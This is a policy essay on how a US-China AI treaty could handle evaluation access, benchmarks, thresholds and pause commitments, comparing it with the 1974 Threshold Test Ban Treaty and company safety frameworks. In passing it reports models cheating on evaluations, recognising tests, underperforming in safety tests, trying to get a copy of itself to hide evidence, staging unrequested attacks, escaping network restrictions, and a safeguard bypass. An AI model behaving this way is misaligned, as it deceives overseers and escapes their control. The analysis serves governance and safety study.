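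A treaty that listed the specific kinds of access evaluators need would soon be out of date. Negotiators in 2022 would probably not have asked for raw reasoning text, because the leading models of the time didn't routinely reason at length before answering. A safer rule would give evaluators whatever access the developer's own safety staff have. That access may need to cover the company's internal systems as well as the model. METR said that an ordinary evaluation before release cannot show whether a model has merely learned to evade the developer's monitoring, because checking this takes deep access to those systems.

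### How long a named test lasts

Named tasks go out of date fastest. In July 2025 Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and the best model scored about 5 per cent. Fourteen months later OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). A saturated test no longer distinguishes between the best models. Tier 4 became saturated in about half of the 2.25 years that the hypothetical precise rule had to last to break even.

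The two scores come from slightly different tests. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) describes a corrected top tier of 43 problems instead of 50, part of an update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch could correct its own test at any time, but governments that had written the 2025 version into a treaty would have had to keep using the faulty problems until they agreed on an amendment.

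Errors like these can also make a pass mark meaningless. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, was for a time the standard test for coding models. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) reports that at least 59.4 per cent of these had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, which is about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the whole set. If those checks rejected every correct solution except the expected one, a perfect programmer who didn't know the expected solutions would score about 84 per cent. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training. A model could then have passed a deployment threshold of 90 per cent by remembering expected answers, while a more skilled model that had not seen them failed.

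Developers could also train on any question printed in a public treaty, so governments would do better to agree on how to choose questions than on the questions themselves. They might appoint a panel of virologists to write new questions each year, keep them secret, and test them on practising virologists first. The average virologist's score would then mean the same thing each year, even as the questions changed.

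Saturation matters less if passing the threshold really does indicate danger. If every new model outscores the virologists and every such model is dangerous, the test is still useful. But Scholefield and colleagues cite Righetti's argument that a model that does badly on a test of dangerous abilities is probably safe in that respect, but may also be safe if it does well. For example, a model may be able to answer questions about biology without being able to guide an amateur through laboratory work.

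Righetti suggested working backwards from a result that would convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial in which some novices have the model's help and others don't. A threshold based on such a trial would go out of date slowly, because "novices succeed more often with the model than without it" means the same thing whatever the model. But the trial could easily take longer than the 30 days of access in the American voluntary scheme.

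### One model, several results

Two laboratories can agree on the tasks and still get very different scores if they use different harnesses. A harness is the software that presents the tasks to a model and carries out its actions. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that the model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness. On the same day, it scored 99.9 per cent with another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view.

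The foundation compares the 62.7 per cent figure with other models' results because those models also use the standard harness. For a safety agreement, the higher figure is probably the better guide, because a customer or an attacker could also use the better software. If the governments had set a deployment threshold of 80 per cent without specifying the harness, OpenAI could have cited one result and a rival government the other.

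Scoring can matter even more. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. METR found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Above a 40-hour threshold? |
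|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

The 40-hour threshold is invented, but it shows the problem a treaty would face without a scoring rule. METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on scores that OpenAI had shared. A conclusion that relies on those scores would be of little use to a foreign government that doubts OpenAI.

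A durable rule would require evaluators to define cheating beforehand, publish the results under each way of scoring it, and compare the highest reliable figure with the threshold. This would last better than METR's usual method of always counting cheating as failure. That method makes sense for measuring how much software work a model can do honestly, but much less sense for testing hacking ability, where getting round the evaluators' restrictions may be the most worrying thing the model does.

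### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators also have to consider whether a model is trying to perform well. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, as well as reasoning about the evaluation. OpenAI had told METR of internal incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* pointed to evidence that some models were beginning to underperform during safety tests, according to *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026).

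This weakens Righetti's argument that a low score is reassuring, and it also makes good behaviour harder to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice. It said it might worry more about a later model that seemed much better behaved, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

None of this evidence shows how often models change their behaviour because they recognise a test. Evaluators can count how often a model's reasoning mentions that it is probably in a test, but a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Nobody yet has a settled way to measure this unmentioned recognition, so a treaty can't sensibly prescribe one.

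Governments could still require evaluators to report any sign of awareness and developers to hand over the reasoning text. They could also forbid developers from training a model to keep suspicious thoughts out of that text, a practice OpenAI avoided with GPT-5.6 Sol. This ban would be precise and useful now, but it would become irrelevant if future models stopped reasoning in words that people can read.

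### What the testing institutes have agreed

The government bodies that do this work have started to write down what they agree on. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. China is not a member. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members dropped "safety" from the name and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

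Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of the San Diego meeting in February 2026. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight areas of agreement. Evaluators should:

- decide what they are testing for before they begin;
- describe their methods so that others can repeat the test;
- match the elicitation to the purpose, which may be a model's best performance or its ordinary performance;
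- check the quality of their results, for instance by reading transcripts;
- report each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
- state the uncertainty and make test conditions realistic;
- consider different languages and cultures.

The members left open whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm, what to do first with limited money and staff, how much to publish about dangerous abilities, how flexible a report template should be, and how to test a whole AI system rather than just the model inside it. NIST (2026), the American standards agency whose AI centre hosted the meeting, called even the points they agreed on "preliminary".

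The institutes agreed on how to conduct and report a test, but their consensus contains no tasks, pass marks or thresholds. This is weak evidence for the division between durable and perishable parts, because the institutes were writing non-binding advice and had no treaty that needed a failing score.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for outside evaluators. One of its rules addresses the common mistake of adjusting a model's instructions until it does well on the questions that will decide its final score. Under this rule, evaluators should use a few questions for exploration, typically 70 to 80 per cent for adjusting their methods, and keep the remaining 20 to 30 per cent unseen until the end.

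This rule would give the two governments a less precise final score, because fewer questions would count toward it. With 200 virology questions, they might keep 50 for the final score. If the model answered 60 per cent of those correctly, the 95 per cent margin of error would be about 14 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 46 to 74 per cent. They would need about 1,000 final questions to cut the margin to 3 points. A clause that bans release above the virologists' average therefore also has to say whether the ban applies only when the model's estimated score exceeds that average, or also when just the top of the range does. The parties could decide this before writing any questions, because the choice doesn't depend on any particular model.

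The July guide does not cover how to interpret results, test agents, or measure whether a model helps people do something they otherwise couldn't, all of which an early agreement would need. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the members will turn to agents next.

### The 150-kiloton limit

Governments have tried fixing a numerical limit before agreeing on how to measure it. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons. That is equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT, or about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

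The delegations wrote the whole Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow before anyone had chosen the yield limit. Timerbaev (2007), a member of the Soviet delegation, recalled in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* that the work took about three weeks. His American counterpart, Ifft, recalled five weeks in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*. The delegations had the text printed on special treaty paper with a space for the limit, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev filled in at their summit.

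Politics shaped the 150-kiloton limit more than physics did. Soviet agencies had wanted a sliding scale, with one or two tests a year above a megaton, a few at 500 kilotons, and so on, but their own delegation saw that this would need stricter monitoring than Moscow would accept. Bill Hyland, a former aide to Henry Kissinger, told Timerbaev a decade later that the American military had wanted 600 kilotons, that Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister had settled on 200, and that Kissinger had then had Nixon ask for 150.

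The treaty was less thorough about measurement. *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1976), a White House release that reproduces the text, shows that each side was to check the other by "national technical means", which in practice meant seismometers outside the other's territory. Seismologists convert the size of a tremor into a yield with a formula of the form

*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*

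where *m* is the magnitude, *Y* is the yield in kilotons, and *a* and *b* depend on the rock. Suppose *b* is 0.75 and an analyst uses a value of *a* that is 0.3 too low for the site. The estimated yield will then be 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5 times, too high, and a legal test of 100 kilotons will look like an illegal one of 250. (These values are only illustrative.) The hard rock at the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan did produce stronger signals than the rock in Nevada, so American estimates based on Nevada came out too high.

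The negotiators knew about this problem, and in a protocol to the treaty each side promised to describe the geology of its sites and give the true yields of two past tests in each distinct area, so that the other could calibrate its instruments. They also recorded an understanding that one or two slight, accidental breaches a year would not count as violations, because even a bomb's builders could not predict its yield exactly.

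But the protocol tied the exchange of data to ratification, and the Senate did not approve the treaty. In 1976 both governments said they would observe the limit anyway, but they still lacked the data they needed to check compliance. By 1985 the Americans had sent 13 inquiries about suspicious Soviet tests and the Soviets had sent 8 about American ones. American newspapers carried accusations of Soviet cheating, and government scientists couldn't refute them because the same data supported estimates both above and below the 150-kiloton limit. British seismologists corrected better for the effect of the rock and got lower estimates. Ifft called the years of argument that followed the "yield wars".

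Some of the delay was political. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, pointed out that how much verification a country needs depends partly on how much it values the treaty and how likely it thinks cheating is. A better way to measure yield also already existed. A companion treaty on nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals, signed in 1976, let American observers put instruments down the hole in some large Soviet projects and work out the yield from the speed of the shock wave. The two governments did not yet allow the same measurement at weapons sites.

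The two sides tried this in 1988, when Soviet scientists measured an explosion in Nevada in August and Americans measured one in Kazakhstan in September. Sykes and Ekstrom, in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, estimated the Soviet explosion at 113 kilotons from seismic records alone, very close to the on-site measurements. Their uncertainty factor was 1.28, which gives a likely range of 88 to 145 kilotons. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the seismic records alone leave about one chance in eight that the explosion broke the limit. The American explosion apparently did exceed the limit. Timerbaev cites a later interview in which the head of the Soviet team put its yield at 180 kilotons.

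In June 1990 the American and Soviet presidents signed a new protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, with on-site inspection for tests above 35 kilotons and shock-wave measurement for tests above 50. Both thresholds were deliberately set far below the treaty's limit of 150 kilotons. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1990), anyone hiding a test above the limit would now have to make it look like a test of about 35 kilotons. That might take a huge underground cavity, years of digging and hundreds of millions of dollars. The treaty came into force that December, sixteen years after it was signed.

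By then American experts had lowered their estimates of past Soviet tests. The committee ruled out any major Soviet violation but could not tell whether there had been a few slight ones.

### What carries over to AI

The treaty's 150-kiloton limit never changed. The parties argued about measurement and access, and had to rewrite the provisions on both before the treaty could come into force. This suggests that AI agreements should settle calibration and access before setting any numerical limit, or at least at the same time. American and Chinese institutes could each test the same openly available model, compare results, and find out why they differed before any obligations depended on them. They should not wait for ratification to do this.

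An AI agreement could also copy the low triggers for inspection. If the deployment threshold is the virologists' average score, outside evaluators might get full access to any model that scores at least half of that. To conceal a dangerous ability, a model or developer would then have to hide most of it, which should be harder than lowering the score by a few points, though nobody has shown how much harder.

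Nobody could tell a nuclear weapon test from a peaceful nuclear explosion by looking at the device, so negotiators agreed to count any explosion at a declared test site as a weapon test and any explosion elsewhere as peaceful. An AI agreement could similarly count any use of a new model outside a declared, isolated test environment as deployment, whatever the developer called it. The deployment duties would then apply if agents escaped from a test.

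The most important limit of the comparison is that an explosion's yield is a physical quantity with one fixed value, even if two laboratories estimate it differently. A model can have more than one correct score, as GPT-6 Astra did with 62.7 and 99.9 per cent. A model's abilities can also grow after the test if somebody writes better software around it, and unlike a bomb, a model may detect that it is being tested and hold back.

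The test ban also required less of its parties. Both had largely finished developing their biggest warheads by 1974, so the limit constrained them without threatening their main plans. They also owned the bombs and the test sites, whereas most frontier models belong to companies. We therefore can't conclude from the treaty that governments would keep to an unverified limit on models they were still racing to build.

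### Requiring the "state of the art"

Drafters can require good tests without naming specific ones. The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Had this clause been in force internationally in 2025, developers would have had to move to a harder test when FrontierMath saturated, and no one would have had to amend the clause.

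"State of the art" is an open-ended standard, so someone has to decide what it requires. In a 1978 case about a nuclear reactor at Kalkar, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court distinguished three similar phrases in German law. Under "generally recognised rules of technology", officials only have to find out what most practitioners accept, which tends to lag behind the best methods. Under "state of technology", the usual German equivalent of "state of the art", they have to consider the experts' disagreements and decide what is necessary. Under "state of science and technology", which applied to reactors, they have to follow the latest research, and if it shows that a precaution is necessary but nobody can yet build it, they may not grant a licence. The court upheld this open wording because fixed rules could have left the public less well protected as knowledge advanced.

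Germany had a licensing authority and courts to apply those words. The EU has a regulator, courts and a code of practice. According to a note in the July guide, evaluations under the code should be valid and reproducible. The United States and China have no common body to decide whether 62.7 or 99.9 per cent is the state-of-the-art result for GPT-6 Astra. The institutes' network could supply a reference text, but its documents record what ten members already accept, so they are closer to generally recognised rules. China might also object to guidance it did not help write.

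If developers interpret the phrase themselves, they might choose technically good tests, since they often know most about testing their own models. But they would also choose how hard to look for reasons to delay a release. Governments could limit that freedom by adding the durable requirements to the phrase: an independent evaluator, access equal to the developer's own, a serious attempt to draw out the model's best performance, and publication of every treatment of the score.

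The best available test may still give no usable answer. METR's specialists evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol carefully, and their work would probably have satisfied a state-of-the-art clause, but their estimates differed more than twentyfold. An agreement can settle in advance who has the burden of proof in such a case. Righetti assumes that governments will have to show that a model is dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues contrast this with the view of Miotti and Wasil, two advocates of an AI treaty, who would require developers to produce positive evidence that a model is safe. The first rule would have let OpenAI release GPT-5.6 Sol given METR's figures, while the second might have delayed the release until someone designed a better test.

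## What must happen when a threshold is crossed

The agreement has to say what a developer must do once a model is found, under the agreed test and burden of proof, to have crossed the threshold. Most drafters make this duty conditional. If testing shows capability X, the developer must have safeguard Y in place before release or halt the release. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gave this form its usual name, the if-then commitment.

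An if-then duty is easy to agree to early. Even a government that doubts any model will help a novice make a pathogen can accept it, because it imposes no burden unless such a model appears. But the burden begins when a developer has a valuable model it wants to sell, which is also when the developer has the most reason to reconsider the wording.

In this form, the two governments' virology clause might say that if a model scores above the average practising virologist, the developer must block dangerous biology requests before releasing it. The drafters still have to decide how good the block must be. If a filter stops 99 per cent of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 200 times has about an 87 per cent chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of getting at least one answer. With a filter that stops 99.99 per cent, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. Real attempts aren't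 independent, since attackers learn from their failures and share methods that work. A clause that requires only "adequate safeguards" therefore leaves open much of what determines the risk.

### Duties of result and duties of process

A duty of result requires a particular outcome. Examples are "No release above the virologists' average" and the ban on large training runs in MIRI's *Summary* (2026). A duty of process requires certain steps, such as testing a model, reporting the results, admitting auditors or justifying the decision to release. A developer could take all these steps and still release a dangerous model.

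Duties of result work well when everyone can recognise the forbidden thing. AMC Insights (2026), a paper from Uppsala University, compares AI with chemical weapons. Chemical weapons inspectors can check for sarin, which has no civilian use, but AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, and the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. The inspection procedures that came into force with the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 still largely work because the weapons have hardly changed, whereas AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months.

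The table shows what drafters need to know before they can write each kind of duty.

| Duty | Kind | What the drafters must know first |
|---|---|---|
| Report training runs and serious incidents | Process | Who reports, and to whom |
| Admit auditors | Process | Who the auditors are and how they protect secrets |
| Give written reasons for a release | Process | Who reads them |
| Wait a fixed time before using a model to build its successor | Process | How long evaluators need |
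| Have a safeguard that works against a given danger | Result | What the danger is and how to tell that the safeguard works |
| Release no model above a given score | Result | Which test to use and what score means danger |

Governments could write the first four duties now, for any model, but they can write the last two only for dangers that people already understand fairly well.

Several American proposals follow this division. In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI recommend that governments require reporting and protect whistleblowers as soon as possible, because these steps build expertise without significantly hindering innovation. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the advocacy group ARI, would have developers file confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated their own research, and report any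 material change within four business days. ARI chose automated research because it thinks this capability is the most likely to advance too quickly for any fixed schedule of rule reviews.

Even if a treaty guaranteed auditors access to every laboratory, the auditing body might be unable to hire anyone qualified to use it. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and many co-authors, describes levels of assurance that range from a short audit to continuous checks designed to work even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor. The higher levels require people who understand frontier models. According to AMC Insights, international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

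A duty to follow a process can also be too weak to stop a release. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal law, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines provision by provision. The law would require evaluation before release, but the evaluator could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead once a deadline had passed. The government might then learn that a model was dangerous and have no power under that law to keep it off the market.

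A middle course is to let an evaluator block a release but limit how it uses that power. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* suggests that any decision to block a model should expire after a set time and be reversible where possible, and that trusted defenders of critical infrastructure should get access before everyone else.

### Martin and Kelly's model

In November 2026, law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly made the case for a US-China agreement in two articles. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, they argue that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for each country. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier models in ways that can be verified, reported and independently audited.

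A simple game with invented payoffs shows why the case for restraint depends on audits. If both countries show restraint, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, the other gets 0 and the racer gets 2, because it gains a lead but may lose control of its models. Let *p* be the chance that the other country shows restraint. Restraint is worth 3*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice if *p* is above one half. Audits can raise *p* by showing each government what the other's developers are doing.

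The result changes if a government values a lead more highly. If racing while the other side holds back is worth 4, the expected value of racing is 1 + 3*p*, which is always more than the 3*p* expected from restraint. Better audits then help only if they catch cheating early enough for the other side to respond and wipe out the gain. So whether restraint is rational depends partly on how dangerous each government thinks a lead would be to the country that holds it, and American and Chinese officials may disagree about this.

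Relying on audits also favours duties of process, because an auditor can check whether a company ran a test or secured its weights much more easily than whether the model is safe.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Scholefield and colleagues would go further and give auditors the authority to halt development. Under their Conditional AI Safety Treaty, an international network of AI safety institutes would set and revise a compute threshold. The institutes or other public bodies would test models above the threshold at intervals during development, with access to the models' inner workings. Accredited private firms could audit each developer's security and management. If the institutes found a model posed an unacceptable risk, the states would have to ensure that its development paused. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and it has no exemption for an international research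 laboratory.

The proposal specifies in advance who judges the risk and what happens if it is unacceptable, but it lets the institutes define "unacceptable risk", so they could respond to a danger nobody had thought of when the states signed. They could also ask a developer for a safety case, a structured argument that the risk stays below a quantified limit. Scholefield and colleagues cite the American goal for nuclear reactors, which is less than one chance in 10,000 per reactor per year of damage to the core, or less than one such accident a century on average across a hundred reactors. Engineers can estimate that risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but there are no comparable failure rates for a model that has just finished training.

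The draft also leaves the burden of proof unsettled. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but the duty to pause applies if they determine that it does pose one. A result as uncertain as METR's for GPT-5.6 Sol might meet neither condition.

It is also unclear how international the decision would be. Scholefield and colleagues expect that only the institute in the developer's own country might be able to run tests that require deep access and security clearance, so the others would have to accept its results. The network could then halt development only if that institute reported the danger. The United States and China would each run these tests on their own models, though China had no single official institute when they wrote. Researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work.

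### Anthropic's promise to pause

No government has yet had to carry out an if-then duty of this kind, but AI developers have. Their safety frameworks are the most direct evidence of what happens to such a duty when a model reaches the capability that triggers it, because the developers wrote some of the clauses years in advance.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into safety levels loosely based on laboratory biosafety levels and set safeguards for each. Under the policy, the company would pause training if its models' capabilities grew faster than it could put those safeguards in place.

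Anthropic is not publicly known to have ever paused under that clause. It removed the clause in a rewritten policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, both from that month, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

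Anthropic did slow down later that year. In August, after its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The company made no known pause while its written promise to pause was in force and slowed down at least twice after dropping it, so the promise was neither enough to produce a pause nor necessary for one.

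### Two biological thresholds

The policy's lower weapons threshold had a clearer effect. By 2025 it covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic asked volunteers to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the system card, plans written with the model's help averaged 63 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for plans written with only the internet.

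Anthropic said it had not established that the model crossed the threshold but could no longer rule it out. The if-then duty still led the company to apply the stronger safeguards. It added filters that check conversations for dangerous weapons content, and more than a hundred security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

About a week before the launch, Anthropic narrowed its security requirement so that it no longer covered theft of model weights by some employees with access to the systems that handle them. The company treated this as a minor clarification. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argued that Anthropic had weakened the requirement just before it applied.

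A higher threshold, for novel chemical and biological weapons, has not triggered a stricter duty. In June 2026 Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that the model had not crossed this threshold. This appears to be the threshold that Anthropic reworded in May. The June finding would have looked very much like a crossing under the old wording, "significantly help".

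People who write a threshold years ahead can easily describe the danger badly, and a company that followed bad wording exactly would sometimes hold back a harmless model. But when a company rewrites a threshold that would restrict its own models, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is correcting a mistake or evading a duty.

### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 rated risks as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or below, and could continue developing it only if that risk was high or below. A new version in April 2025 stopped rating the risk that remained after safeguards. It instead required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk from models with Critical capabilities, both during development and at release. This replaced a fairly precise rule with an open-ended standard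 that OpenAI itself interprets.

For cyberattacks, Critical means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI first treated a model as High, the level below, in February 2026. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that on 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also paused any internal work on Astra that was not done under stronger controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model, and it began releasing the model two days later.

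Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. These limits matter a good deal if they work. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, the model carried out an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 per cent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*.

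So the Critical clause changed conduct, but the model still reached customers less than four weeks after OpenAI's first warning. OpenAI also decides who counts as a trusted tester. Biometric Update points out that each company sets its own criteria for trusted users, so people in different countries face different rules for equally powerful tools.

OpenAI's strongest measures that autumn followed incidents and tests of its models' behaviour. In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent got past network restrictions. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

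### Which clauses held

| Clause | Early wording | When it mattered | Effect on conduct | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, pause | Pause training if safeguards fall behind | No publicly known use | None known | Dropped in February 2026 unless the company has a significant lead |
| Anthropic, lower weapons threshold | Stronger filters and security | Treated as reached in May 2025 | New filters and security controls | Security requirement narrowed about a week earlier |
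| Anthropic, higher weapons threshold | Applies if a model can "significantly help" | Judged not crossed in June 2026 | No stricter duty | Threshold apparently reworded in May 2026 |
| OpenAI, Critical cyber level | Release only if safeguards bring the risk down to medium | Reached in September 2026 | Partial pause, then restricted access | Replaced in April 2025 by "sufficiently minimize" |

All four clauses changed before or around the time they mattered. The two that affected companies' behavior required safeguards that a company could add and still release its model. The promise to stop while competitors continued did not last long enough to be seen working.

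### The companies' reasons and their critics

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if careful developers stop and others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the world may be less safe. OpenAI had similarly allowed itself, in 2025, to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI now gives the cost of its September pause as a reason for common rules. In a 30 November post, summarised in Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), it proposed industry-wide limits that developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. A week earlier, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that developers stay below common limits until their ability to monitor AI behaviour reached "a certain concrete milestone".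 He did not say what the first limit should be, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*.

Both proposals would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the actual next words in a passage probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is 1/(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*). For example, a model that gives two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so the limit would be a minimum perplexity.

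Perplexity is easier to measure than danger, but two governments would need to use the same secret text and divide it into words in the same way. Perplexity also misses much of what makes a model capable. A developer could keep it above the floor and still make a model far better at hacking by rewarding it for completing tasks. This may be why OpenAI wants other evaluations as well.

Another way to deal with competition is for developers to pause together. Alaga and Schuett (2023), cited by Scholefield and colleagues, propose that when one developer's model fails an agreed test, the others also pause some of their work, and all resume once they have suitable safeguards. The developer that finds a danger then loses less ground by reporting it. But a company that is behind could gain from a rival's failed test only if it kept working, so it might not join, or might hide work it was supposed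 to pause.

Critics reply that the companies' incentives are the problem. ARI warns in its proposal that without independent checks the safety rules rest on "developer-made promises". The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that self-regulation amounts to no regulation. It cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80 per cent of it non-cancellable. Anthropic would therefore owe more than $400 billion even if it stopped training models, which gives it a strong reason to continue.

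Amodei now wants binding rules. His outline for legislation includes government authority to block unsafe models, mandatory safety thresholds, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. He still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants to ban superintelligence permanently, answered that laws are better than blog posts and that AI too powerful for humans to control should be illegal.

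### From companies to states

Four clauses from two companies are weak evidence about how states would behave. A company can rewrite its own policy at any time, while a state that wants to end a treaty duty has to persuade the other parties or withdraw openly. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 only after giving six months' notice, which at least gave Russia time to prepare.

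In other ways, countries are harder than companies to hold to a promise. Governments can turn a company's voluntary promise into law, and some American states have begun to do so. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam, in *United States*. A developer in California may still rewrite its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. No higher authority could impose even that requirement on the United States or China. Their armed forces may also want the hacking abilities that OpenAI restricted.

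Governments have the same competitive reason as companies to drop a promise to pause, and probably a stronger one, since they also fear losing wars. A treaty can weaken that reason by binding the main rivals at the same time, which a company's own policy can't do. The record is therefore stronger evidence against unilateral promises to stop than against joint ones. It also suggests that governments would more readily keep a duty to add filters or restrict access than a duty to hold back a finished model. If each government interprets its own duties, we should expect some to interpret a threshold more narrowly than they did when they signed.

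### The suspension of June 2026

In June 2026 the American government stopped the use of two frontier models without a published criterion for doing so. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Amazon's chief executive told Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, about it. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes a 24-hour scramble that ended with an order to Anthropic. The Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict foreign access to sensitive technology, to make the company suspend access for foreign nationals, including those it employed.

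The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, for 18 days. Anthropic said the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave no specific details of the security concern. It is still unclear whether anyone independent confirmed the Amazon researchers' findings.

The government also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Informal negotiation ended both restrictions within weeks, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). The paper cites the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary regulation.

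Anthropic had also been in a dispute with the Pentagon, which labelled it a supply chain risk in March after the company sought limits on the use of its models. There is no public proof that the dispute influenced the June order. But without a published criterion, the government couldn't easily show that it would have treated another company the same way. In August the government declined to publish its planned framework for access to frontier models, according to Leicht's *Locked Down*.

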